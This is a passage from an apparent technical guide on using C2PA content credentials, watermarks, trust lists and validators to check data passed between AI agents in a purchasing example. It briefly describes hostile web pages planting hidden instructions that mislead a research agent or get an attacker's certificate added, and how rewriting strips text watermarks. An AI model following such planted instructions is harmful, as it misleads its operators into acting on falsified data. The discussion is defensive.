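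The statement would let P treat an unsigned table that R attributes to D as a fault. P still wouldn't know whether an attack or a badly configured framework caused it, but it could hold the order and ask for the table again. The statement doesn't protect P if R conceals that D was the source, because P then doesn't know which rule to apply. P's contract with R would have to cover that case, for example by requiring R to name the source of every price, even when R can't supply a record.

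P has no such promise for W's pages. Most publishers don't sign, so P should treat a missing credential there as normal and judge the page by other means. P could check an important price against a second source, or send large orders based on unsigned pages to a person for approval.

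## Soft bindings, which recover a record that has been lost

When R's chart reaches P without its manifest, P can ask R to send it again. C2PA also lets P find the manifest without R's help by using a soft binding, which identifies an asset by its content instead of its exact bytes. P's software can use the soft binding to search a manifest repository, a database where the signer has left a copy of the manifest. C2PA calls a credential with this kind of backup a Durable Content Credential.

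### Watermarks and fingerprints

An invisible watermark encodes an identifier in tiny changes to the content, for example to the brightness of many pixels. A fingerprint is a value that software computes from the content without changing it. The software uses features such as the broad pattern of light and dark in a picture, so a resized copy gets the same value or a close one.

A watermark has to be in the picture before release, and an attacker may be able to remove it. A fingerprint also works for pictures already in circulation, but the software has to search the whole repository for the nearest match and may pick the wrong one.

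The signer records either kind in a soft-binding assertion, which gives the value and the name of the algorithm. C2PA recommends using an algorithm from its own list. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) counted 53 entries on the list in September 2026, 44 of them watermarks and 9 fingerprints. P's software can read a watermark only if it has a detector for that watermark's algorithm.

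Watermarks hold very little data. TrustMark, an open image watermark, carries 61 bits in the mode that Kazempourradi and colleagues tested, which is too few for the 122 random bits in a C2PA manifest identifier. The repository therefore gives each manifest a shorter number and keeps a table that links this number to the identifier.

### Recovering the chart's manifest

Suppose R watermarks the chart, signs it and places the manifest in a repository. A gateway then shrinks the PNG and saves it without the manifest. C2PA defines a standard web interface for what follows, the Soft Binding Resolution API:

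1. P's software finds no manifest in the chart, so it runs a watermark detector and reads the number. If R had used a fingerprint, the software would compute the fingerprint instead.
2. It sends the value and the algorithm's name to the repository. It can also upload the whole chart and leave the detection to the repository.
3. The repository returns the identifiers of matching manifests, up to ten by default. Each may come with a similarity score from 0 to 100 and the address of another repository that holds the manifest.
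4. P's software fetches the manifest by its identifier. By default it receives the whole manifest store, so it recovers D's manifest along with R's.
5. It compares the manifest with the chart.

Adobe's *CAI Soft binding resolution API* describes a working service that follows this procedure for TrustMark watermarks.

The last step is difficult because the gateway changed the chart's bytes, which makes the hard binding fail. According to C2PA, a validator can't distinguish a modified asset from a search that found the wrong manifest, and it must reject the manifest in either case. C2PA also forbids using a soft binding as a hard binding. P's software can still make a looser comparison if R stored a fingerprint of the chart in the manifest. It computes the same kind of fingerprint from the chart it received and accepts the match if the two are close enough.

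In one of C2PA's use cases, a company receives a signed picture, but some of its older programs strip manifests. Its software watermarks the picture on arrival and stores the manifest in an internal repository. After the older programs have finished, the software reads the watermark, recovers the manifest and adds it to the new record as an ingredient. Because the company both adds and reads the watermark, it has less reason to fear a forged one. This approach would suit R's operator well, who could use it around a framework that drops the records of images.

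### Why a soft match is weaker evidence

False matches are practically impossible with a hard binding, but soft bindings produce them even when nobody is attacking. Kazempourradi and colleagues ran TrustMark's detectors on four versions of each of 85 unmarked images. Depending on the variant, the detector reported a watermark in at least one version of 5.9 to 15.3% of the images. The researchers recommend checking for the expected number instead of accepting any watermark the detector reports. But if P already knew R's number, it wouldn't need a watermark to find the manifest. If P doesn't know the number, it has to look up the detected one in the repository, where a number produced by a false alarm should usually match nothing.

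Watermarks also fail on genuine copies. PixelSeal, which gave the best balance of quality and robustness for images, preserved 98.8% of its bits after ordinary JPEG compression. But all 256 bits were correct in only 31.8% of the images, so a lookup that needed the exact number would fail for most of them. TrustMark, which adds error correction, recovered the exact number every time at its default strength, but its output was no better than chance when the researchers cropped images to the middle half of each side.

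For fingerprints, the risk of a false match grows with the repository. If it holds *N* assets and an unrelated pair matches with probability *p*, the expected number of false matches for each query about an unregistered picture is

`N × p`

If each comparison has a one in ten million chance of a false match, a repository of about 100,000 pictures produces one false match per hundred queries, and a repository of ten million produces one per query. At that false-match rate, the best permissively licensed fingerprint identified 65.0% of altered copies. Most of the false matches came from near-copies in a catalogue of product photographs, the sort of material a purchasing agent handles.

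An attacker can also copy a watermark from a genuine picture onto a false one, and P would then recover a valid manifest for the wrong picture. C2PA's defence is the stored fingerprint, but *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) warns that an attacker can craft a picture whose fingerprint collides with the original's and so inherit its history. The fingerprint can also leak information. Anybody who reads the manifest can read the fingerprint, and Kazempourradi and colleagues cite attacks that rebuilt recognisable images from several common fingerprints. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes replacing the fingerprint with a mathematical proof that two fingerprints are close, which doesn't reveal the original one.

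R's chart is a harder case than the photographs in these tests. R probably makes all its charts from one template, so they resemble each other more than photographs do. An attacker who makes one supplier's bar taller changes only a small part of the picture. The watermark may well survive, and a fingerprint that ignores small differences may still match. P would then match the falsified chart to R's genuine manifest.

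P should therefore use a recovered manifest mainly to find out whom to ask. Unlike a newspaper reader, who can't ask the photographer for the original file, P's software can request the chart from R again, check its hash, and compare the bars with the figures in D's signed table.

### How a text watermark works

The summary can carry a watermark as a statistical pattern in its wording. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the watermark in Claude, the company's language model, which R might use. That watermark is based on SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2024.

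A language model often has several good candidates for the next word, such as "overcast" or "grey" after "The weather today was cold and". The software normally chooses among them with a random number. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice. The Next Web (2026) describes this selection as a knockout bracket among candidates drawn from the model's probabilities.

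In a simplified version with one round, the software uses the key and the preceding words to assign every possible next word a value of 0 or 1. These values look like coin tosses to anyone without the key. The model draws two candidates, and the software keeps the one with the value 1, or either one if the values are equal. At least one of two different candidates has a 1 in three cases out of four, so about 75% of freely chosen words have the value 1, compared with 50% in ordinary text. A detector with the key recomputes the values and counts the 1s.

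When only one word fits, both candidates are the same word, so the key has no effect and the word dilutes the pattern. Anthropic's examples are "2 + 2 =" and the second word in the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*. The figures below are calculated for the simplified version, assuming a free choice at one word in three.

| Length of text | Ones expected without a watermark | Ones expected with a watermark | Chance that unmarked text scores as high |
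|---|---|---|---|
| 60 words | 30 | 35 | 1 in 8 |
| 300 words | 150 | 175 | 1 in 430 |
| 1,200 words | 600 | 700 | 1 in 200 million |

The full method has several rounds and gets more evidence from each word, so Claude's detector should do better than this. Anthropic confirms that confidence grows with the length of the text but gives no detection rates or minimum length. The Next Web suggests that a detector can pick up the pattern across 500 or 1,000 words.

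Many of the 300 words in R's summary are suppliers' names, prices and delivery dates. If only one word in ten were a free choice, the expected count would rise from 150 to 157.5, and about one unmarked text in five would score at least that high. Program code has the same problem. Anthropic notes that code generally contains less of the watermark because much of it has to be exact.

Rewriting removes the chosen words and can also spoil the values of the words that follow, because the detector computes each value using the preceding words. If it used the previous four, replacing every fifth word would spoil every value in the text. Anthropic expects light editing to leave some of the watermark and a complete rewrite to remove it. The Scholarly Kitchen (2026) points out that nobody can know in advance how much rewriting between those extremes is enough to remove it. If P's own model condenses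 the summary, it generates new words, so R's pattern largely disappears.

Even perfect detection wouldn't recover R's manifest. Claude's watermark contains no information about the user, the organisation or the conversation. It indicates only that Claude was probably involved, and P already assumes that a model wrote the summary. A text watermark could in principle carry a record number, but each extra bit would need more free choices of wording, which a short factual summary lacks.

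### Claude and Microsoft 365

Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide to comply with the EU's marking rules. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark covers all current Claude models, including those accessed through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. On six older models, text may not reliably carry the watermark if a developer changes the temperature or related settings, which control how randomly the model chooses words. Agent developers often lower the temperature to get more repeatable results.

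P probably couldn't check the summary anyway, because Anthropic's detector is in private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists and researchers, and for selected companies that must check their own Claude output. For files such as PNGs, Anthropic attaches a C2PA credential and offers a free public checker. The credential is ordinary metadata, so if Claude generated R's chart, R would still have to add its own watermark.

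Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) strongly criticizes the text watermark, objecting to any hidden purpose influencing the choice of words. The evidence on quality is reassuring but doesn't answer that objection. Google compared users' ratings across roughly 20 million Gemini responses and found no significant difference between those with and without the watermark. The newsletter thezvi defends the method on these grounds and notes that Google has used it since 2024, with a public detector.

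Other critics worry about what people will infer from a detected mark. Masnick argues that a yes-or-no label groups people who write in a second language, and some disabled people, with those who use AI to deceive. A translation by Claude carries the full watermark, although the ideas are the original author's. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that even proofreading may trigger detection, though Anthropic says a few corrections might leave too little to register. The absence of a mark also proves little, because somebody can remove it by substituting words, as Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* explains. These objections apply to agents too. If P's software ranked marked text below unmarked text, it would penalise a careful translation and reward a supplier who had disguised an advertisement.

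Microsoft (2026) combines three kinds of mark in its Microsoft 365 office software:

| Mark | Where it appears | What can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA credential | Files that the Copilot assistant creates | Editing or co-authoring the document |
| Office provenance marker | Word, Excel and PowerPoint files that somebody created or edited with AI-capable Office software | Converting the file, or saving it in a program that drops the metadata |
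| Text watermark | Text that a model generates, in chats and documents | Rewriting the text |

Microsoft added its own marker because C2PA doesn't yet support continuous editing by several people. The marker survives such editing but conveys much less than a credential. It is an identifier stored inside the file, and it doesn't show that AI wrote any particular passage, or even that anybody used the AI features to write one. If R extracts the text of a supplier's Word report, the credential and the marker are lost and only the watermark remains. R then can't use any of the three to find a record of who wrote the report.

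### The price table and the web page

D's table can't carry a watermark in its prices, because changing a digit changes the data. D could hide a number in the row order, but eight rows have only 40,320 possible orders, enough for about 15 bits, and sorting the table would erase the number. Spacing and field order don't work either, since canonicalisation standardises both.

D could compute a fingerprint for the table, but it would be misleading because a fingerprint treats near-copies as the same item. Today's table may differ from yesterday's by only a single digit, but that difference matters when the table lists prices.

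A fingerprint makes more sense for W's page. The publisher could compute one from the wording and register the page's credential under it. W's conversion to plain text breaks a hash of the HTML, but the fingerprint could still match, and R could then find the publisher's manifest. R still couldn't rely on every sentence, because somebody could insert a hidden instruction into 8,000 characters without changing the fingerprint much.

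### Record identifiers and content hashes

Agents have a simpler option than reading a watermark, because their messages have room for an explicit identifier. A C2PA manifest identifier is `urn:c2pa:` followed by a random 36-character code, 45 characters in all. D can send it with the table, and P's software can then fetch the manifest from the repository with a single request, which the resolution API already supports.

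This lookup is exact. If an attacker attaches the identifier of a genuine manifest to a false table, P's software fetches the manifest, compares the hashes and finds a mismatch. A copied identifier is therefore much less dangerous than a copied watermark. The method also uses few resources, and the identifier replaces a manifest of several kilobytes in every message.

Software can drop the identifier as easily as it drops a manifest, especially if both are in the message's metadata. R can reduce this risk by writing the identifier into the visible text of the summary. When R's software condenses its notes, it can also keep the identifier in its text, as in "Supplier A charges 100 (record urn:c2pa:...)". A model may miscopy a character, but because the codes are random, the incorrect identifier will almost certainly match no record rather than the wrong one.

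A content hash doesn't have to travel at all. P's software canonicalises the table it received, computes the hash and asks the repository for a manifest with that hash. This works even if every piece of metadata has gone, but it fails if anybody has changed a value or removed a row. The identifier and the hash therefore complement each other:

| Change on the way to P | Lookup by identifier | Lookup by canonical hash |
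|---|---|---|
| A framework drops the metadata | Fails, unless the text repeats the identifier | Works |
| A gateway changes the spacing | Works | Works |
| R drops a column | Finds D's manifest, but the hash doesn't match | Fails |
| An attacker changes a price and deletes the identifier | Fails | Fails |

In the last case, the failed hash lookup can still warn P if D has promised to register every table.

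C2PA's definition of a manifest repository allows searches by any content binding, including a hash, but the standard query takes an algorithm from the soft-binding list. According to Kazempourradi and colleagues, one of the nine "fingerprints" on that list is a cryptographic digest, so a repository that supports it could answer exact-match queries through the existing interface.

If the repository is offline when P wants to place an order, neither lookup will work, and P must wait or proceed without the manifest.

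### What a lookup reveals

The repository's operator learns from every lookup who is handling which item, and when. In C2PA's interface, software that searches for or fetches manifests normally logs in first, so the operator can link each query to an account. If P uploads the chart instead of sending a fingerprint, the operator also receives the chart. Masnick quotes a warning from WITNESS that verifying content can create a record of a person's behaviour without their consent.

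The same record is commercially useful to companies. Suppose D runs its own repository. When P looks up the manifest for the price table, D learns that P is one of R's customers and could offer to supply P directly. The timing may also reveal that P is about to buy.

Online checks of whether a certificate is still valid carry a similar risk. They can reveal which asset somebody is validating, so the C2PA specification makes them optional. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that downloadable lists of revoked certificates would protect privacy much better than individual queries. A repository could apply the same idea by letting customers download each day's manifests in bulk. P's software would then search its own copy, and D wouldn't see which table it was looking for.

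Bulk downloads suit price tables that D sells to many customers, but D can't publish confidential tables this way. For those, R can fetch the manifest and send it to P with the summary. D already knows that R has the table, so the request reveals little. P then needs the repository only if the manifest gets lost between R and P, and it can ask R for another copy first.

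## Trust lists and validation, which decide whose signature counts

Anyone can create a key pair, write D's name into a certificate and sign a false price table. The signature will verify because it matches the key in the certificate. P therefore needs a reason to believe that the key belongs to D's operator, whether D's manifest arrives with the table or comes from a repository. C2PA addresses this with a list of certificate authorities that validators accept.

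### The C2PA Trust List

The Trust List contains trust anchors, the certificates of authorities that may issue signing certificates for hardware and software products. P's validator tries to trace D's certificate back to one of these anchors. If it can't, it treats D as an unknown signer.

An X.509 certificate also specifies what its key is for. Version 2.2 added the purpose `c2pa-kp-claimSigning`, and the Trust List applies only to certificates that include it. D's HTTPS certificate therefore doesn't count, even if a listed authority issued it. Earlier versions relied on certificates meant for protecting email or signing documents, and C2PA notes that adding one of those purposes helps with older validators. Each anchor can have a start date and an end date, so C2PA can stop accepting an authority's new signatures from a certain day and still accept time-stamped ones from before it.

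A separate list covers the authorities that certify time-stamping services. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* compares such a service to a notary. A certificate may be used for claims or time-stamps, but not both, so someone who steals D's signing key can't use it to backdate D's signatures.

A validator must include C2PA's anchors but may add others, and C2PA recommends letting users add their own. A validator may also keep an "address book" of individual signers whom the user knows from direct dealings. This suits P well, because P's company can exchange certificates with D's operator when they sign a contract, and D then needs no certificate from a listed authority. But an address book entry can't be used to validate other certificates, so D has to send P its new certificate after each renewal. Time-stamps still need an authority on the separate list.

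The address book must start empty, and the validator may change it only at the user's request. For an agent, the user should be a person at P's company. If P's model could add entries, a hostile web page might cause it to add an attacker's certificate.

### Which products get a certificate

C2PA admits products through its conformance programme, which opened in June 2025 according to the World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*. When C2PA accepts a manufacturer's or software company's application, it puts the product on a public list, and a certificate authority on the Trust List can then issue a claim-signing certificate for it. Makers of validators can apply too, and certificate authorities join the Trust List through the same programme.

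Before this, validators used an interim list. C2PA planned to accept new certificates for that list until the end of 2025 and then freeze it. Existing certificates remain valid for older products until they expire.

The applicant is the company behind a product, so a photographer who buys a C2PA camera doesn't need to apply. D's operator would submit an application for its price service, and R's operator for its research agent, unless they sign through another company's product.

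### Validation step by step

C2PA lists the phases of validation "in no particular order". For D's price table, P's validator could proceed as follows:

1. **Signature.** The validator finds the claim and its signature, and tests the signature with the public key in D's certificate. If anyone has changed the claim, the test fails.
2. **Certificate.** It looks for a path from D's certificate to an anchor, and checks that the certificate has the right purpose and uses a permitted algorithm.
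3. **Time-stamp.** It checks that the time-stamp belongs to this signature and comes from an accepted authority. If so, it uses that time instead of the current time to decide whether D's certificate was in force.
4. **Revocation.** It looks for a stored response from the certificate's issuer confirming that the issuer had not revoked the certificate. If there is none, it may ask the issuer online or skip the check.
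5. **Assertions.** It hashes each assertion and compares the result with the claim. It also checks that there is exactly one hard binding and an account of how the table came about. For D's custom `com.example.tool-call` assertion, it checks only the hash.
6. **Content hash.** It hashes the 400 bytes and compares the result with the hard binding.
7. **Ingredients.** It checks any earlier manifests. D's table has none, but R's summary does.

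A failed time-stamp doesn't make the manifest invalid. The validator records the problem, ignores the time-stamp and checks D's certificate against the current time instead. The fault may therefore go unnoticed for months, until D's certificate expires and the manifest fails. P should check the time-stamp when the table arrives, while D can still replace it.

Revocation is harder to check, partly because version 2.3 first requires the validator to try to find out the certificate's status, but then makes the online query optional. If the validator does make the query and the manifest has a time-stamp, the issuer's response must cover the time of signing, yet each response typically covers only a few days. Suppose that P checks a table that D signed last month, and the issuer replies today that D's certificate is good. Today's response doesn't cover last month, so under the literal wording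 the validator must treat the certificate as revoked. A developer who follows that wording and one who follows the evident intention will build validators that give different results. D can avoid the problem by storing a status response with each signature, as C2PA recommends.

### Well-Formed, Valid and Trusted

Each check produces a success code, an informational code or a failure code. From these, the validator assigns the manifest one of three states, each of which includes the requirements of the one before:

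| State | What the validator has established |
|---|---|
| Well-Formed | The manifest follows the format and contains the right assertions |
| Valid | The signature matches, its certificate was in force, and the validator found no revocation |
| Trusted | The certificate leads to an anchor that the validator accepts, or is in its address book |

The asset gets its own validation result. D's table is Valid if its manifest is Valid or Trusted and the content hash matches. P's software should check the table's result as well as the manifest's.

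The definitions of these states don't quite fit the detailed procedure. Under the definitions, a manifest from an unknown signer can be Valid without being Trusted. In the procedure, however, the validator looks for an anchor before it tests the signature and rejects the claim if it finds none. Taken literally, the procedure would prevent such a manifest from becoming Valid. The open-source C2PA library follows the definitions. Its documentation on docs.rs lists three results (Invalid, Valid and Trusted), and a manifest can be Valid without a known signer.

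If D's table passes every check, P knows that somebody with D's key signed the record and that nobody has altered the table since, but the prices may still be wrong. C2PA's trust model covers only the signer's identity. The consumer, who is outside the model, uses that identity and other signals to decide whether to believe the assertions. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that verification cannot reveal events that nobody recorded.

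A Trusted result also doesn't mean that the signer is the one P expected. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* describes re-signing attacks, in which an attacker strips a manifest and attaches another with altered assertions. Suppose an attacker makes one supplier's bar taller in R's chart and exports the picture from a C2PA-enabled editing program. The chart then has a genuine manifest from the program's maker, and P's validator returns Trusted. A person might wonder why a picture editor had signed a research firm's chart, but P's software will detect the mismatch only if it compares the signer with the one it expects from R. It therefore needs a list of expected signers for each source.

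### The 2026 security analysis

The most thorough outside examination of C2PA is by Golaszewski and colleagues at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the forensics company Hacker Factor and the US National Security Agency. They examined version 2.2 of the specification, several validators and version 0.1 of the conformance programme. They ran sample files through public validators and made their own samples with a Google Pixel 10 phone.

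They also made the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols. In a formal analysis, researchers describe a protocol mathematically and use software to search every way it could run while an attacker intercepts and changes messages. If the signer and validator can finish a run with different versions of a value, the protocol doesn't protect that value. In C2PA, they always finished with the same assertions for a claim, but could finish with different time-stamps.

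The researchers judged C2PA against five goals. C2PA claims only the first two in this table, and the researchers consider the other three essential.

| Goal | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Detect changes to the credential | Validators may accept signatures made with a compromised key |
| Detect changes to the protected part of the file | The same |
| Agree on the time-stamp | An attacker can replace it |
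| Give the same result in every validator | Validators contradict each other |
| Detect changes to any part of the file | An attacker can change data in an exclusion range |

The study concludes that C2PA fails all five goals. For the two goals that C2PA claims, this conclusion depends on keys being compromised. In a February 2026 talk about the same work, announced in the UMBC Cyber Defense Lab's *Talk* (2026), the researchers accepted that C2PA makes changes to assertions detectable but called this insufficient. The formal result supports that milder description. P can treat D's record as good evidence as long as nobody else has D's key, so P needs to find out quickly when somebody does.

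#### Replaced time-stamps

Because D's signature doesn't cover the time-stamp, anyone with the manifest can remove the time-stamp, send a hash of D's signature to an accepted time-stamp authority and attach the new time-stamp it returns. Golaszewski and colleagues altered the time-stamp of an image, and validators displayed the date without noting that it might not be the original.

An honest authority adds the current time, so an attacker who asks for a new time-stamp can make a record look newer but not older. This is harmful for prices because January's table could look like June's. The attack works only while D's certificate is valid, because the time-stamp must fall within that period. P can avoid it by relying on the query time and the date of the newest price, which D's signature covers.

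The researchers suggest putting a time-stamp in a signed assertion. D could obtain this time-stamp before signing, which would prove that D signed after that time. The usual outer time-stamp proves that D signed before a later time. If an attacker replaces the outer time-stamp with a newer one, the interval gets longer but still contains the time when D signed.

#### The revoked Nikon certificate

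In 2025 Adam Horshack showed that Nikon's Z6 III camera could sign an image it hadn't taken. Nikon paused its C2PA service and announced that it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. The pause only kept new users from installing certificates. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), existing users could keep signing as long as they didn't sync their cameras with Nikon's cloud service, because syncing would have removed their certificates.

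Nikon revoked the certificate of Horshack's camera in November 2025. More than six months later, Golaszewski and colleagues found that Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature on his AI-generated image as valid, while Verifieddit, another conforming validator, reported it as invalid. Neither tool showed the revocation, so users would not have learned why the results differed.

The same weakness would be more expensive in the purchase example. If somebody stole D's key, P might keep placing orders from forged tables even after D's operator had the certificate revoked, until a person noticed. P's validator should therefore treat a missing revocation check as a failure. To protect its privacy, P can ask about each supplier's certificate once an hour and reuse the answer, instead of sending a query for every table. The issuer then learns only that P deals with D.

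The researchers prefer downloadable revocation lists, but C2PA forbids claim generators to use them because the lists can be large and a validator would need one from every authority it encountered. That is a burden for software that opens pictures from all over the web, but it matters much less to P, whose suppliers may use only two or three authorities.

#### A false location in a Pixel photograph

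Google's Pixel 10 Pro places a photograph's GPS position in an exclusion range, which the hard binding doesn't protect. When the researchers changed the position in one such picture, ProofMode Verify, a conforming validator, didn't detect the change and displayed the false location.

The exclusion lets people remove their location before they share a picture. The researchers recommend protecting the whole file and using additional signatures for later removals. Under version 2.3, a validator must issue an informational code when a hash excludes more than the manifest, but a user may never see it. P's software can read the code and reject any chart that triggers it. D's table doesn't have this problem because it has no exclusion range.

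#### Credentials that expired

The Arizona Secretary of State's office signed an image in a C2PA pilot. The image validated in January 2025 but failed in two validators a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. They point out that US rules require organisations to keep election records for 22 months and some financial records for 25 months.

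McCollum (2026) identifies an unexpected benefit of this in *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems*. Human rights groups worry that someone could use long chains of credentials to profile a journalist, and credentials that stop validating limit how far back an automated profile could reach. This doesn't help P's auditor, so on the day of the order P should save a time-stamp that validates, the issuer's status response and P's own validation results.

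According to McCollum, the study found that web validators that ask users to upload a file receive the whole file, its provenance data, the user's internet address and the time of the check. Even a validator that works in the user's browser contacted a server once a minute during a session. P should run its validator on its own machines, or the validator's operator may learn which price tables P is studying.

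#### Conformance by self-report

Golaszewski and colleagues found that the conformance programme certified products based largely on what companies reported about them, without examining the source code or testing how the products worked. The programme also had no security requirements for validators. A certified validator might therefore fail to follow the specification, and one that does follow it still inherits the specification's weaknesses.

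A high assurance rating does not guarantee that a product signs all the important metadata. C2PA listed the Pixel 10 at its highest assurance level, and the researchers agreed that it complied with the specification, but the first version left important metadata out of its signed claims. The UMBC Cyber Defense Lab announcement also criticises the specification for being long and complex, leaving important features optional, and allowing validators to ignore malformed fields.

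#### What C2PA changed

The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the C2PA specification incorporate some of the researchers' suggestions, though the researchers' summary doesn't list which ones. One of their complaints was that claims lacked version information. In version 2.3, a claim generator can declare which version of the specification it used, and software that validates an ingredient can record which version and trust list it applied. Both declarations are optional. C2PA also clarified how validators should handle responses about revocation.

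The researchers found that version 2.4 addressed none of their remaining concerns. C2PA does not appear to have published a detailed reply. The researchers' recommendations include mandatory revocation checks, time-stamps that nobody can replace without detection, consistent validators and independent security audits. Until these are in place, they advise against relying on C2PA for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence.

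That advice fits a reader who has to accept whatever a public validator displays. P's company can choose its validator, make optional checks compulsory and agree on rules with its suppliers, all without waiting for a new version. However, its records will still look different to an auditor who uses a standard validator.

### One product, many agents

A trust list of products works reasonably well for cameras. If a picture's manifest names the camera maker, a newspaper may not need to know which of two identical cameras took it. Agents running on the same product may differ much more, because each has its own instructions, tools and owner.

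Suppose R's operator rents its agent from a vendor, V, which signs the output of every agent on its platform. A supplier rents another agent from V and instructs it to write favourable comparisons. Both agents' summaries are Trusted and have V's certificate, so P can't tell them apart by the signature. V could add the customer's name in a custom assertion on the "created" list, which would make V responsible for its accuracy. R's operator could also get its own certificate and sign outside V's system.

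Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish four kinds of identity that a signature might need to convey:

| Kind | In the purchase example | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that R uses | Until its developer retrains it |
| Agent | R's instructions, tools and permissions | A session or a task |
| Workload | The running copy of R that wrote this summary | Often minutes |
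| Delegated | R's authority to act for a person or company | As long as the permission |

A C2PA certificate identifies the company or product that signs, so it matches none of these exactly. The claim and its assertions can name the software and the model. R's operator would need custom assertions for the other details. MCP and A2A don't solve this either. Otsuka and colleagues classify identity as outside MCP's scope and note that A2A leaves identity decisions to other protocols.

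Companies often don't distinguish between their own agents. Otsuka and colleagues report survey findings that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. They also cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities, a much broader category than agents, which found 144 for every human identity, far too many for a manual application for each.

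R's operator could automate the process by running its own certificate authority, and P could add that authority to its validator. Each copy of R would then receive a certificate that lasts an hour. Systems such as SPIFFE, an open standard for identifying running programs, already issue short-lived certificates after checking the program that requests one. A thief would have little time to use a stolen key, so revocation would matter less. But every summary would need a trusted time-stamp, or its manifest would fail validation once the certificate expired.

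At 10,000 jobs a day, a certificate for each job would mean 3.65 million certificates a year. The operator could instead keep one key in a signing service and put a job number in each manifest. P and the auditor could still trace a bad summary to the job that produced it, though they would have to trust the operator's numbering. This setup is probably enough for the purchase example. Separate certificates make more sense when the operator runs copies of R on other companies' computers, where somebody might steal a key.

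A certificate cannot guarantee what the agent will do next. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same model can give different answers to the same input, and that an attacker can change an agent's behaviour through its prompt without changing the model. For example, a hostile page can mislead R without changing R's certificate.

### When validators disagree

C2PA describes the assertions in a manifest as trust signals that "can be used by a human". A person who gets an odd result can look at the picture, try another validator or call the photographer. P's software may place an order a fraction of a second after validation, so someone has to decide in advance what each result means.

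The informational codes are the main difficulty, because they neither accept nor reject a manifest. P's operator could set these rules for price data:

| Result | Meaning | Rule for P |
|---|---|---|
| `signingCredential.ocsp.skipped` | The validator did not make an online revocation check | Check before ordering, unless a recent answer is available |
| `signingCredential.ocsp.inaccessible` | The issuer did not answer | Try again, and hold large orders |
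| `timeStamp.mismatch` | The time-stamp belongs to something else | Ask D for a new one, and look into the cause |
| `timeStamp.untrusted` | The time-stamp's authority is not on the validator's list | Treat the table as having no time-stamp |
| `assertion.dataHash.additionalExclusionsPresent` | The hash leaves out more than the manifest | Reject the table |

Two validators can follow the specification and still return different codes. They may have different trust lists or support different versions, and one may query issuers online while the other doesn't. A validator may also ignore a feature it doesn't support and process the rest of the manifest. This keeps old software useful for photographs, but with D's table, the ignored feature might be one that would have changed P's decision.

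Even rare disagreements add up. Suppose that two validators differ on 1% of manifests, independently each time, and that a research job involves 500 of them. The chance that they agree on all 500 is

`0.99^500 ≈ 0.7%`

Validators' results would differ mainly for particular signers and features, but two copies of P with different validators could easily place different orders from the same data. An attacker who can choose which copy receives a false table will choose the one with the more lenient validator.

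P's operator should therefore run the same validator version and trust list on all copies of P, and update them together. The software should save the versions and result codes with every order, so that an auditor who gets a different result six months later can find out whether the evidence has changed or only the rules. The operator should also test each update on saved manifests before using it for real purchases, since a new trust list could make the validator treat a regular supplier as an unknown signer.

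P and R can use different validators, but they need to identify when their rules differ. If R accepts D's table without a revocation check and P requires one, P may reject a source that R has already used. P would then have to discard the summary or ask R to rewrite it. The contract could specify the minimum checks, which would take less work than discovering the difference during a purchase.

### Naming the person or organisation behind an output

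The identity assertion from Creator Assertions, in which a person or organisation proves control of an identity, is another way to tell V's customers apart. V would sign the claim to show that its platform produced the summary, and R's operator would sign the identity assertion, which covers the summary's hash, to show that it stands behind it.

An attacker who rents another agent from V can't copy the operator's identity assertion to a different summary, because the hash won't match. But the attacker can still write the operator's name in an ordinary text field, so P must accept the name only from an identity assertion that passes its own check.

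That check needs extra software and another trust decision. A standard validator would confirm only that nobody had changed the identity assertion since V signed the claim. C2PA no longer defines how such an assertion must express identity, so the assertion's security depends on the identity specification its creator chose. P therefore has to decide which kinds of identity credential it accepts and who may issue them. A certificate for R's company from an authority P knows would be more useful than proof of control over a social media account.

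R's operator should sign automatic output with the company's identity, and use an employee's identity only when that person has approved the particular item. If R's software signs every summary automatically with an employee's key, the assertion proves that the software had access to the key, but not that the employee read the summary. Using the company's identity also keeps employees' names out of records that other companies may store for years.

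For P's order, the supplier mainly needs to know whether P's company authorised the purchase. An identity assertion can name the company but doesn't prove that P may spend a million dollars. Proof requires a grant of authority with limits, such as a signed access token. When one agent passes authority to another, the limits should narrow at each step. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for checking such chains over several hops. Until one exists, the supplier could ask P's company to confirm large orders directly.

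## Live and partial output, which must be signed before it is complete

C2PA's basic method requires a finished asset, because the claim generator hashes all of it before signing. R's summary may still be unfinished when R starts sending it. R's model produces text in small pieces, often a word or part of a word, and R's software can forward each piece immediately. P then has most of the summary before R can compute its hash, and may already have started to act on it. Video has a similar problem, and C2PA has relaxed the requirement for it, first for recorded films and then for live broadcasts.

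### Checking a recorded film in fragments

Streaming services cut a film into fragments so that people can start watching before the whole file arrives. With a single hash of the film, a player couldn't check anything until it had the last fragment. C2PA therefore lets the signer build a Merkle tree with one leaf for each fragment, the same structure that D could use for the rows of a large price table. The manifest comes first, in a short initialisation segment that also holds technical data for the player. The manifest stores one row of the tree, and each fragment carries the other hashes needed to check it.

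In C2PA's worked example, each hash in the stored row covers four fragments. To check the third fragment, a validator does the following:

1. It hashes the initialisation segment and compares the result with the manifest.
2. It hashes the third fragment.
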